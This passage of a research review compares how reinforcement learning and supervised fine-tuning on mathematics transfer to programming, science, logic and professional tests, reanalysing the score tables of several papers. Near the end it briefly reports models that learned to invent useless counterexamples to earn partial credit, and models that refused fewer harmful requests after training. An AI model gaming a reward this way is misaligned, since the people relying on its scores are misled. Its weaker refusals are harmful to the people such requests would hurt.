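| Pretrained | none | 70.1 | 64.8 |
| Pretrained | DeepScaleR | 82.0 | 39.2 |
| Pretrained | Countdown | 23.8 | 35.4 |
| Pretrained | both | 66.5 | 62.0 |
| Instruction-trained | none | 82.9 | 62.8 |
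| Instruction-trained | DeepScaleR | 78.1 | 53.6 |
| Instruction-trained | Countdown | 79.9 | 61.2 |
| Instruction-trained | both | 80.5 | 54.4 |

The average score on the two tests fell in all six training runs. Li and colleagues suggest that mathematics and programming call for different kinds of reasoning. If so, it is hard to see why NVIDIA's and Mistral's models improved.

Model size does not explain the difference, since NVIDIA's smaller models were about as large as these. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained an even smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 competition problems. The pretrained base model, which has 4 billion parameters, improved from 58.5% to 82.9% on HumanEval and from 44.1% to 61.1% on MBPP.

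Yin and colleagues' result also makes two other explanations less likely. A model evidently needs neither distilled reasoning nor a long training run to benefit, because theirs had no distilled reasoning and trained for only 60 rounds, which took about three hours on eight processors. Li and colleagues' runs on a single data set lasted about 470 rounds.

How much room a model has to improve may matter more. On HumanEval, Yin and colleagues' model and the pretrained model that Li and colleagues trained on DeepScaleR both finished at about 82%. The instruction-trained model started at about that score, so it had less to gain. Its losses were also small, between 4 and 8 of the 164 problems.

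Answer format best explains the largest losses. Training on DeepScaleR raised the pretrained model's HumanEval score by 12 points but cut its MBPP score by 26. Both tests ask for short Python programs, so a real loss of programming ability should have lowered both scores. Li and colleagues presented the tests differently, with three worked examples before each MBPP problem and none before HumanEval problems.

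Another experiment by Li and colleagues shows how much the template, the fixed text around each question, can affect scores. They tested a pretrained model that they had trained on logic puzzles on MBPP three times, changing only the template. It scored 3.0%, 51.8% and 64.4%. With their standard template, the puzzle training seemed to have lowered the score by 13 points. With the most favourable one, the model did almost exactly as well as before training. They did not repeat this check on their mathematics-trained models, so it supports the format explanation but does not prove it.

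Countdown may have caused a related problem. Its answers are single lines of arithmetic, and rewarding only these does little to keep a model producing complete programs. Adding the DeepScaleR problems reversed most of the drop in the pretrained model's scores. When Li and colleagues trained on mathematics and programming together, the programming average reached 75.1%, slightly above the 74.0% from programming alone.

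Format doesn't explain every result. The instruction-trained model lost about 9 points on MBPP after training on DeepScaleR, and nobody has explained why. Other experiments found no change. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026), two kinds of fine-tuning on Omni-MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, left single-attempt performance on LiveCodeBench about the same. But one of the methods, RL on four-turn conversations with a teacher, made the model better at using feedback to correct its programs. Single-attempt scores alone would not have shown this transfer from mathematics to programming.

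The starting model's family may matter too. Apart from Mistral's, all the models above that improved at programming come from Alibaba's Qwen family. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. The Qwen model was a base model and the Gemma model was instruction-trained, so the experiment can't separate the effect of family from that of earlier training.

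### Why programming improves

Yin and colleagues ran a control that the other experiments lack, training the same 4-billion-parameter model on ordinary chat prompts instead of mathematics. A separate reward model, trained to predict which responses people prefer, scored the answers without being given the correct ones. Scores rose to 82.3% on HumanEval and 56.4% on MBPP, compared with 82.9% and 61.1% after training on mathematics.

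Most of a pretrained base model's programming gain may therefore have little to do with mathematics, since nearly any sensible RL might teach it to answer questions carefully and completely. The comparison is imperfect because the chat prompts covered many subjects and may have included some programming. Practice in answering questions is also less likely to explain the smaller gains of NVIDIA's models, which were already good at answering programming questions before RL began.

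One explanation for those gains is that programming contests contain a lot of mathematics. A problem might require counting the arrangements of objects that satisfy a rule, and a model that has become better at counting arrangements will write a better program. Chen and colleagues sorted the LiveCodeBench problems by topic to look for this effect. The problems come from two contest sites, LeetCode and AtCoder. They used LeetCode's own labels for its problems and had an OpenAI model label the AtCoder problems.

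Training on mathematics alone raised accuracy in every topic, with especially large gains in mathematics, counting and combinatorics. Later training on programming brought significant further gains in simulation, text processing and graphs, where success depends more on careful implementation and knowledge of data structures. Shared mathematical content therefore explains part of the improvement from mathematics training, but it can't easily explain why topics with little mathematics also improved.

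Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) favour a different explanation in *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*. They compared a model's accuracy on each problem before and after RL, and found that the gains were more closely related to the problem's difficulty than to its topic. Problems that the model already solved fairly often tended to improve most. In the responses to those problems, they found clearer structure, more care with edge cases, and final answers that agreed better with the preceding reasoning, but no new knowledge.

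These habits would help with almost any program, so they could explain gains across all topics. However, Liu, Wang and colleagues do not report how often each change occurred, and the extra care with edge cases was clearest in a model they had trained on programming. The link with difficulty also does little to show whether the model learned better planning or more mathematics. RL reinforces existing successes, so performance should improve most on problems within the model's reach in either case.

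The two teams disagree less than Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest. Chen and colleagues stress that every topic improved, although Liu, Wang and colleagues describe them as attributing the gains mainly to mathematical topics. Neither team compared topics among problems of equal difficulty, which would help separate the effects of topic and difficulty. Their results on difficulty do conflict. Chen and colleagues saw large gains on problems that their starting model solved less than 20% of the time, though they measured this after training on programming as well as mathematics.

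Cheng, Huang and colleagues suggest a third possibility, that RL changes which method a model chooses. They collected 16 responses to each of 240 questions from their Qwen model before and after RL on mathematics, and used a language model to group the responses by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, with the largest drop on programming tests.

In one LiveCodeBench problem, the task is to find the smallest difference between two numbers in a list whose positions are at least a certain distance apart. Before RL, the model's 16 responses used three methods. Afterwards, all 16 used binary search, which finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range where it could be. In another problem, the task is to find where one piece of text occurs within a given distance of another. Before RL, all 16 responses compared the occurrences pair by pair,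 which can be very slow for a long text. After RL, 11 of the 16 used binary search.

LiveCodeBench runs programs under a time limit, so a faster method can turn a failed program into a successful one. A change in methods could also explain the losses. If training on mathematics makes a model favour a few methods, its programming should improve on problems where those methods work and get worse on problems that need a method it now rarely tries. Cheng, Huang and colleagues showed that the choice of methods changed, but they did not test how much of the change in programming scores it caused.

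## Controlled experiments from mathematics to logic, science and professional knowledge

Programming is close to mathematics because both require exact, step-by-step work and both are common in pretraining text. Logic puzzles, medical questions and legal documents have less in common with mathematics, and training on mathematics affects performance on them less predictably. In several experiments, it raised scores on some of these tasks and lowered scores on others, and the direction often depended on the base model.

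### Training on one subject at a time

Cheng, Hao and colleagues used their Guru data set to measure transfer between six domains: mathematics, programming, science, logic, tables and simulation (predicting what a program will do). For each domain, they trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B and one of Qwen2.5-32B, both pretrained base models, on 3,000 problems from that domain. They then tested every copy on all six domains.

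Scores in mathematics, programming and science tended to rise whichever domain the training problems came from. Scores in logic, simulation and tables improved little unless the training included problems from the same domain. Mathematics training thus helped with programming and science questions but did little for logic puzzles. The larger model showed almost the same pattern, but also made modest gains on tables. A copy trained on all 18,000 problems did about as well in each domain as the copy that specialised in it, so mixing the domains did not seem to hurt performance.

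Cheng, Hao and colleagues suspect that pretraining explains the difference between domains. Qwen models were pretrained on a lot of mathematics, code and science, so RL on almost any subject may bring out abilities they already have. Their pretraining text probably included far fewer logic grids, so they need training on them. This explanation fits the results, but it rests on a guess about what the pretraining text contained.

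Answer format explains these results less well than it explained some of the programming losses. Guru's mathematics, science and table tasks all require a boxed answer. If practice at boxing answers had produced the gains, table tasks should have improved about as much as science tasks, but in the smaller model they did not. Mathematics training also improved programming, where answers are not boxed.

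Difficulty is harder to rule out as an explanation for weak transfer. Within mathematics and programming, training on other subjects readily improved scores on easier tests such as MATH500 and HumanEval, but improved scores on AIME and LiveCodeBench much less. Scores hardly changed on the tests where they started lowest. One of these tests, ARC-AGI, requires the model to work out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and apply it to a new one. ARC-AGI is both hard and unlike most pretraining text, so either property could be what prevents transfer.

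The experiment may also understate losses, because the team tested each model every 10 training steps and kept the version with the highest average across 13 tests. If a model became broadly weaker late in training, the team would have kept an earlier version.

### Medicine, law and finance

If transfer depends on similar reasoning, as Hu and colleagues argue, training on mathematics should help with programming but not with law or finance, where a model has to interpret documents and weigh incomplete information.

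They tested this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the small distilled model from which DeepScaleR and four other models in their audit started. They trained one copy on 40,000 mathematics problems and another on 40,000 questions from other subjects, leaving out mathematics, programming and simple recall of facts. A third copy trained on programming. They also ran the mathematics training on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an instruction-trained model from Meta. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

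| Test | Qwen 1.5B before RL | After mathematics | After other subjects | Llama 3B before RL | After mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 84.2 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 44.4 | 51.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 17.5 | 20.3 | 18.3 | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 47.4 | 51.4 | 49.3 | 56.1 | 39.5 |
| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | 61.6 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 46.7 | 51.8 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.1 | 20.1 | 53.5 |
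| LegalBench (law) | 58.6 | 58.5 | 58.4 | 58.7 | 58.5 |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 41.4 | 28.5 | 30.0 |
| TabFact (facts in tables) | 66.8 | 67.8 | 65.8 | 55.3 | 66.2 |

After mathematics training, the Qwen model gained 3.13 points on mathematics tests and lost 1.81 points on average across the other 12 tests. Eight of those 12 scores rose, including six of the seven in programming, and only FinBench and MedQA fell by more than half a point. The average is negative because Hu and colleagues weight each test by its number of answers. The unweighted average of the 12 changes is about +0.5 points.

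Differences between mathematical and financial reasoning also don't explain the drop in finance well. Training on mathematics lowered the FinBench score by 7.3 points, training on programming by 4.8, and training on other subjects by 10.6. Training on other subjects also lowered the MedQA score slightly more than training on mathematics did. Further RL seems to have hurt this small model's answers about finance regardless of the training subject.

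Hu and colleagues reply that professional subjects vary so much that skills don't transfer even among them. Their comparison of reasoning steps only weakly supports this, because the average divergence between two knowledge tests was 0.19, almost the same as the 0.18 between mathematics and programming, where they report good transfer.

The Llama model is a more serious problem for their conclusion. It gained 6.47 points in mathematics and 1.41 points elsewhere, and both gains were statistically significant. Hu and colleagues still call their findings consistent across base models, because the change in mathematics exceeded the change elsewhere by about 5 points for both models. A third run, using the Qwen model with the DAPO algorithm, had a similar difference. But a constant difference shows only that mathematics benefited more than other subjects. On their average outside mathematics,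 the Qwen model got slightly worse and the Llama model slightly better.

The Llama results also reverse the expected order of subjects. The model's MedQA score rose by 33 points, while its score on MBPP, which tests programming, fell by almost 17. Solving mathematics problems can't have taught the model that much medicine, so it probably already knew many of the answers but had failed to give them in a form the scorer could read. A formatting change may also explain much of the drop on MBPP, as it seems to in other experiments.

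### Longer training and harder problems

Hu and colleagues also trained the Qwen model on mathematics for longer and tested it every 100 steps, with one pass through the problems taking about 600 steps:

| Training steps | Change in mathematics | Change on other tests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +1.74 | −0.31 | 2.06 |
| 300 | +3.19 | −0.63 | 3.82 |
| 600 | +4.53 | −0.92 | 5.45 |
| 1,000 | +5.26 | −1.43 | 6.68 |
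| 1,200 | +4.72 | −1.47 | 6.19 |

Longer training made the model more specialised, mostly because its mathematics improved. The drop in its scores outside mathematics grew by just over a point during the whole run. It is safest to compare these scores only with one another, because something besides training seems to have changed since the earlier run. After one pass, this model scored 72.6% on MATH500, compared with 87.1% in the earlier run and 84.2% before any RL, even though its other mathematics scores rose. A change in the testing or scoring could explain this gap.

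Other work suggests the effects of longer training are also harder to forecast outside mathematics. Cheng, Huang and colleagues fitted curves to a Qwen model's scores over its first 200 steps of RL on mathematics, then continued training to step 350. The curves predicted the later mathematics scores well, but predicted programming and planning scores less reliably.

The choice of problems can matter as well as their number. In a separate Guru experiment, Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps on their full mathematics collection, and another copy on a harder selection. To make the selection, they removed problems that a weak model almost always solved, along with problems whose reference answers looked unreliable. The scores, in per cent, were:

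| Test | Trained on all problems | Trained on harder problems |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.8 | 21.7 |
| MATH500 | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 82.3 | 73.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 11.1 | 10.7 |
| HiTab (tables) | 56.5 | 53.5 |
| MultiHiertt (several tables) | 32.0 | 35.5 |

Harder problems led to better mathematics but worse performance on HumanEval, where accuracy dropped sharply after about 100 steps. Both columns describe trained models, so the lower HumanEval score doesn't mean the model got worse than before RL. The two table tests moved in opposite directions by six or seven questions out of 200, which could easily be chance. The evidence that hard problems reduce transfer therefore comes mainly from HumanEval, where the difference was 15 problems out of 164. NVIDIA also moved its AceReason models on to a small set of hard mathematics problems, and they finished with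 better programming scores than they started with.

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether transfer grows with model size. The study used pretrained and instruction-trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It trained them on the harder Guru mathematics problems, in order of increasing difficulty, and repeated each configuration three times.

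The models improved on mathematics tests outside the training set, but their scores on HumanEval and on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions from many subjects, barely changed at any size. On Zebra puzzles, larger models got worse as training continued, most clearly those with 14 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues suggest that intensive training on mathematics may interfere with the reasoning these puzzles need.

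Other explanations are possible. The evaluation limited each response to 4,096 tokens, so a model that learned to reason at greater length might reach the limit before finishing the grid. The evaluation also used only 200 puzzles. The clearest decline came on mid-sized puzzles, so size alone doesn't explain the result.

The flat HumanEval scores are more surprising, given that Yin and colleagues raised a smaller model's score by 24 points with mathematics alone. One likely reason the larger model did not improve is that Tan and colleagues gave unusually explicit instructions for programming problems, requesting complete Python code with all necessary imports and the exact function definition. The base model therefore had less to gain from learning how to present a program. The harder training problems may also have limited transfer, as they seem to have done in the Guru experiment.

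### The same problems, two different models

After training Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same mathematics problems, Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested both models on 14 tasks outside mathematics. On eight of these, one model improved and the other got worse. Here are some of the results, with the score in per cent before RL to the left of each arrow:

| Test | Qwen3-14B-Base | Gemma-3-12B-IT |
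|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| MATH500 | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Science (scientific knowledge) | 42.2 → 46.4 | 36.7 → 32.5 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 36.1 → 37.0 | 39.2 → 38.7 |
| ACPBench (planning questions) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
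| ToolUse (writing tool calls) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

Gemma's earlier instruction training may account for some of these differences. On the planning questions, Qwen started 15 points behind Gemma and finished about a point ahead, partly because Gemma's score fell. Qwen's gain may therefore include skills that Gemma had already learned from instruction training.

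Gemma also improved much less at mathematics. Its AIME score rose by 2.5 points, compared with almost 19 for Qwen, and several of its scores outside mathematics changed by more than 2.5 points. Its 9-point gain on ToolUse is therefore hard to attribute to the transfer of mathematical skill.

The researchers scored HeadQA and MC-TACO by comparing the probabilities that the model assigned to possible answers, so it did not have to write an answer in a particular format. On HeadQA, neither model's score changed by more than a point, so mathematics training seems to have had almost no effect on the models' ability to answer healthcare questions. This makes the Llama model's 33-point gain on MedQA seem even more likely to be due to format. On MC-TACO, however, Qwen gained 13.5 points and Gemma lost 8.4, which answer format cannot explain.

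Individual responses show that a score can fall for different reasons. One ToolUse question was a request for five facts about axolotls, with their sources. Before RL, Qwen wrote a single correct tool call. After RL, it wrote the same call but then made up the rest of the interaction and repeated the call, and the scorer marked the response wrong. The model could still write the correct call, but it no longer stopped there.

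After RL, the model gave the wrong answer to a HaluEval question it had previously answered correctly, using the required format both times. The question asked which of two magazines had started first, *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women*, and supplied a passage dating *Arthur's Magazine* to the 1840s. The model had to judge whether "First for Women was started first" was an invented claim. At least one loss was therefore not a formatting problem, but a single example can't establish how common such mistakes were.

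Both models also scored lower on two tests of refusing harmful requests. Qwen lost about 8 points on each, and Gemma lost less than 2.

### Improving at mathematics without mathematics problems

If training on mathematics improves science or conversation, the gain may come from the mathematics or simply from RL. Yin and colleagues separated these possibilities by comparing mathematics problems with chat prompts. The two kinds of training had similar effects on the programming of Qwen3-4B-Base, and the researchers found much the same for mathematics:

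| Test | Before RL | After RL on mathematics | After RL on chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 38.7 | 41.3 | 43.6 |
| AIME (average of 2024 to 2026) | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 43.4 | 43.4 | 49.0 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics problems helped more on AIME, the hardest mathematics test here for these models, but made little difference on MATH500. In the same experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, chat training also came close to mathematics training on MATH500 (81.0% compared with 82.4%) and did better on AIME (15.7% compared with 13.5%).

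RL on either mathematics or chat made the model reason more accurately on MATH500, so the gains did not come just from learning to present answers. Yin and colleagues sorted the errors and found that the share of responses with faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% to 19.6% after mathematics training and to 20.0% after chat training. Only 1.8% of the base model's responses combined correct reasoning with a badly formatted answer.

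If RL on chat prompts can improve a pretrained model's mathematics almost as much as RL on mathematics problems, the model's gains in other subjects after mathematics training may also come from RL in general rather than from practicing mathematics.

In this experiment, mathematics training showed its clearest benefit in conversation. It more than doubled the model's score on Arena-Hard, where a language model judges responses against those of GPT-4. Chat training still did much better, and it stayed ahead under a different judge. The scores depended heavily on the judge, though. The mathematics-trained model won 64.2% of comparisons under the original judge but 32.8% under Gemini 3.8 Flash.

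Mathematics training did not measurably improve the 4-billion-parameter model's performance in science. Chat training appeared to raise its GPQA Diamond score by almost 6 points, but this was only about 11 more correct answers out of 198. When chat training was repeated with two smaller reward models, the score was slightly below the base model's. Even training on web questions, mostly about science and technical subjects, lowered the score from 43.4% to 38.9%. A small change on this test is therefore weak evidence that training helped or harmed scientific reasoning.

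### How well each factor predicts transfer

Across these experiments, the base model is the most useful predictor of what mathematics training will do. Using a different base model reversed the direction of change on more than half of Cheng, Huang and colleagues' tests and turned Hu and colleagues' average loss into a gain. RL on almost anything can substantially improve a model that often fails to answer questions properly, but a model that already answers them well has less room to improve and more room to get worse.

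Similarity of reasoning is a rough guide to which fields benefit from training on mathematics. It correctly suggests that programming should gain more often than law or medicine, but it does not explain why FinBench scores fell more after training on other subjects than after training on mathematics, or why planning scores rose in one model and fell in another.

An explanation based on pretraining exposure fits the broad pattern in Guru, where training on unfamiliar subjects improved performance on familiar ones but not the reverse. However, researchers rarely know exactly what data a model was pretrained on, and unfamiliar tasks are often also the hardest. A direct test would compare familiar and unfamiliar tasks on which the base model scores the same.

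The difficulty of the target task is easier to measure, and in Guru scores rose more on the easier tests. There is less evidence about the effect of the training problems' difficulty, and the one large difference was on a test of short programs. Longer training widened the gap between mathematics and other subjects in the one small model where Hu and colleagues tracked it, but even after two passes through 40,000 problems, scores outside mathematics had fallen by only about 1.5 points on average.

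## Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same mathematics

Developers can use a set of mathematics problems for RL, or for SFT on worked solutions. Many researchers believe that the two methods have very different effects outside mathematics, and often summarise this as "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". The phrase comes from the title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, who trained models on arithmetic and navigation tasks and tested them on versions with new rules or a different visual appearance. According to a summary by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, models trained by RL did better on the new versions than models trained by SFT.

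Those tests used tasks similar to the training tasks, and the SFT solutions contained no long chains of thought. They don't show whether the slogan also holds when a model is trained on mathematics and tested on programming. NVIDIA's comparison with a model that scored 19.3% on LiveCodeBench doesn't show this either, because the two models had different starting points. Huan and colleagues ran a fairer test.

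### One base model, two training methods

Huan and colleagues started from Qwen3-14B-Base. They used 47,000 problems, taking the easier ones from DeepScaleR's data and the harder ones from SimpleRL's. For SFT, they used correct solutions generated by Qwen3-32B.

Qwen3-32B can answer in two modes. In thinking mode it writes a long chain of thought before its answer, and in non-thinking mode it goes straight to a shorter solution. Huan and colleagues trained one copy of the base model on the long responses and another on the short ones. They trained a third copy by RL, using GRPO and a reward that depended only on the final answer. The scores, in per cent, were:

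| Test | Base model | SFT, long solutions | SFT, short solutions | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
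| CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

RL raised the AIME scores about as much as SFT on long solutions did, so a gap in mathematical skill can't easily explain the differences on other benchmarks. RL raised the LiveCodeBench score by 10.9 points, while SFT lowered it by 7.8. On IFEval, RL raised the score by less than a point and SFT lowered it by 27. Science was an exception, since both methods raised the GPQA score by more than 13 points.

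Supervised fine-tuning on short solutions barely improved the AIME score, but it lowered the IFEval score as much as fine-tuning on long solutions did. The drop therefore isn't a side effect of becoming good at hard mathematics.

Huan and colleagues matched the two methods at about one and a half passes through the problems, but the runs differed in other ways. During RL the model wrote 16 attempts at each problem, more than 1.1 million in total, while SFT used about 70,000 solutions. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, was 50 times higher for SFT. Other teams use the same two learning rates, so the experiment is a good guide to common practice, but it can't show whether SFT would cause the same losses with a lower learning rate or longer training.

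*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also compares models trained only on mathematics, with similar results. RL left the model with a fairly even mix of skills on non-reasoning tasks. SFT sharply improved a few skills and pushed others below the level of the base model. Even with RL, the gains outside mathematics were small.

### The Transferability Index without the planning questions

For the group of other reasoning tests, Huan and colleagues print a Transferability Index of 79.6 for RL and 68.6 for SFT on long solutions. These figures suggest a modest advantage for RL, but they don't match the scores in the table. Applying the formula to those scores gives about 84 for RL and 86 for SFT. (The printed 68.6 is also the SFT model's score on ACPBench, so it may be a copying error.) The relative gains are:

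| | RL | SFT, long solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | +35% | +31% |
| LiveCodeBench | +37% | −26% |
| ACPBench | +511% | +541% |
| HeadQA | +7% | −7% |
| Average of these four | +148% | +135% |
| Average on mathematics | +176% | +157% |
| **Index** | **84** | **86** |
| **Index without ACPBench** | **15** | **about 0** |

ACPBench, which tests planning, accounts for about 87% of the summed relative gain for RL. Without it, the RL index falls from 84 to 15. The gain on ACPBench does not support the idea that RL transfers better, because both SFT models scored higher than the RL model on that test.

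These large gains come from the base model's suspiciously low score of 10.7%. Cheng, Huang and colleagues measured 54.3% for the same base model. After RL on nearly the same problems, their model scored 66.1%, close to the 65.4% that Huan and colleagues found. The two teams' results differ substantially only for the untrained model, by almost 44 points, which strengthens the suspicion that answer format lowered Huan and colleagues' base score. If 54.3% is the better measurement, RL improved the planning score by about 22% in relative terms instead of 511%.

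A single test also accounts for 88% of the summed gain in the non-reasoning group. The score on CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, rose from 10.0% to 28.2% after RL. Without CoQA, the RL model's index falls from 29 to less than 5. On the other three tests, RL mostly preserved what the base model could already do.

Huan and colleagues also give the RL model's average on the other reasoning tests as 60.0%, but the mean of its four scores is 51.0%. Its lead over the model fine-tuned on long solutions is therefore 5.7 points, not 14.7. Most of that lead comes from programming, and the programming result is the experiment's strongest evidence for a difference between the methods.

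### Lost abilities and changed habits

The SFT models' lowest scores look like severe forgetting. But Huan and colleagues also tested Alibaba's own instruction-trained Qwen3-14B, which has the same two modes as Qwen3-32B, and those results suggest another explanation:

| Test | Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, not thinking | Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, thinking | SFT on long solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 90.5 | 42.9 | 42.3 |
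| HaluEval | 70.7 | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| CoQA | 44.1 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| MC-TACO | 74.9 | 66.1 | 38.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 51.8 | 81.0 | 21.9 |

The first two columns are for the same model with the same parameters. Its IFEval score is 48 points lower in thinking mode, but turning that mode on can't have erased its ability to follow instructions. On IFEval, HaluEval and CoQA, the SFT model scores almost the same as Alibaba's model in thinking mode. Much of the apparent forgetting on these three tests may therefore come from the habit of writing a long chain of thought before answering, which lowers scores on them.

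In one example, the model had to repeat the user's request word for word before writing anything else, then write a resignation email with a title in double angle brackets. The SFT model broke the first instruction by discussing what the user wanted. It then repeated itself for more than 3,000 tokens and never wrote the email. The RL model repeated the request and wrote a polite email, but used an ordinary subject line instead of the bracketed title.

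This explanation is incomplete. SFT on short solutions lowered IFEval and HaluEval just as much, although those solutions contained no long thinking. Thinking mode raised the LiveCodeBench score of Alibaba's model by 29 points, so a habit of thinking at length shouldn't by itself explain the SFT model's drop in programming from 29.7% to 21.9%.

### Training on the model's own text

In 2026 Huan and colleagues revised their paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning and changed their explanation of transfer. They now attribute it to on-policy training, in which the model learns from its own text, whether the training signal comes from RL or supervised learning.

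SFT can also be on-policy. A developer can have the model attempt each problem, keep the attempts with correct answers, train the model to reproduce them, and repeat with the updated model. This resembles GRPO without the penalties for wrong attempts.

The source of the text might matter because SFT pushes harder on tokens to which the model gives low probability. For each token in a solution, training pushes up the score that the network gives that token, with a strength proportional to one minus the token's current probability. The push is therefore about ten times as strong for a token with a probability of 0.01 as for one with a probability of 0.9. Text that the model has just written consists mostly of tokens to which it gave high probability, so training on that text requires little adjustment. Another model's text can contain many unlikely tokens, including turns of phrase unrelated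 to the mathematics. Huan and colleagues also measured larger shifts inside the models after off-policy SFT than after RL.

Experiments with other aims support the idea. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) used SFT to shorten a model's chain of thought. A 7-billion-parameter model quickly learned to write less and kept its accuracy on MATH500 when it was trained on responses freshly sampled from the current model. When it was trained on a fixed set of responses, it shortened its reasoning only modestly and lost substantial accuracy. The SFT objective was the same in both cases, so the comparison is informative about the effect of the text's source, but it covers only mathematics. Cheng, Huang and colleagues also cite *Retaining by Doing* (2026), in which Chen, Razin and colleagues identify on-policy data as a major reason RL causes less forgetting.

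On-policy training doesn't guarantee a good result, however, because the reward also matters. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to disprove false mathematical statements by producing counterexamples. They began with SFT on 1,000 examples, all about false statements. The share of true theorems the model recognised as true fell from 27% to zero, because it had learned to offer a counterexample to every statement.

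They then continued training with GRPO, again using only false statements, and tried two rewards. One depended only on the outcome. The other gave partial credit for a proposed counterexample that satisfied the statement's conditions, even if the conclusion still held for it, and penalised the model for declining to answer. In the main run, both models disproved about 50% of the false statements in the test set, but the model trained with the outcome reward recognised 65% of true theorems, compared with 34% for the model trained with partial credit.

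Both runs were on-policy, so the source of the training text can't explain the gap. Zouak and colleagues attribute it to the partial credit. Under that reward, a well-formed but useless counterexample could earn 0.35 points, which encouraged the model to invent counterexamples that didn't work. The test contained only true theorems, so a greater readiness to accept any statement would also have raised the score. The experiment also covered only mathematics, but it shows that two on-policy runs with equal success on the training task can have quite different side effects.

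### Eight passes instead of one

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) challenge the slogan more directly in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They argue that earlier experiments often stopped SFT too soon. To test this, they trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions by Qwen3-32B, keeping only solutions with correct answers. They used the same base model, solution-writing model and learning rate as Huan and colleagues.

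After one pass through the solutions, Ren and colleagues saw a familiar pattern in which mathematics improved a great deal, programming and science improved little, and instruction following got worse. When they continued to eight passes, the scores outside mathematics rose well above the base model's. LiveCodeBench went from 37.5% before training to 55.1%, GPQA Diamond from 44.1% to 63.3%, and IFEval from 64.2% to 68.9%.

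During training, the scores followed a pattern that Ren and colleagues call dip and recovery. On several tests outside mathematics, they fell early, returned to their original level and then exceeded it. Mathematics scores sometimes dipped too, but more briefly. A researcher who tests a model during the dip will conclude that SFT has damaged it, although continuing the same run would have improved it.

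A possible cause is that the model learned to produce long reasoning before it learned to use it well. Early in training, its responses became much longer, and the longest ones tended to coincide with the worst scores. The model had learned to explore alternatives but often kept returning to unproductive ones. Later its responses became shorter, and in the correct ones it checked results more.

This may explain the drop in programming performance that thinking mode could not explain. Huan and colleagues stopped SFT after one and a half passes through the data, perhaps in the middle of the dip. Their model's endless reasoning about the resignation email also resembles the behaviour that Ren and colleagues saw early in training. The match isn't exact, because Ren and colleagues found a small gain in programming after one pass, while Huan and colleagues found a loss.

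Eight passes also means eight times as many updates, so Ren and colleagues checked whether repetition itself mattered. They compared three schedules with 640 updates each, changing the number of solutions and how many the model studied per update:

| Test | Before SFT | 20,480 solutions, one pass | About 2,500 solutions, eight passes | 20,480 solutions, eight passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.7 | 48.0 | 61.7 | 66.0 |
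| LiveCodeBench | 37.5 | 45.4 | 51.7 | 55.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 44.1 | 46.8 | 59.9 | 63.3 |
| IFEval | 64.2 | 59.8 | 63.4 | 68.9 |

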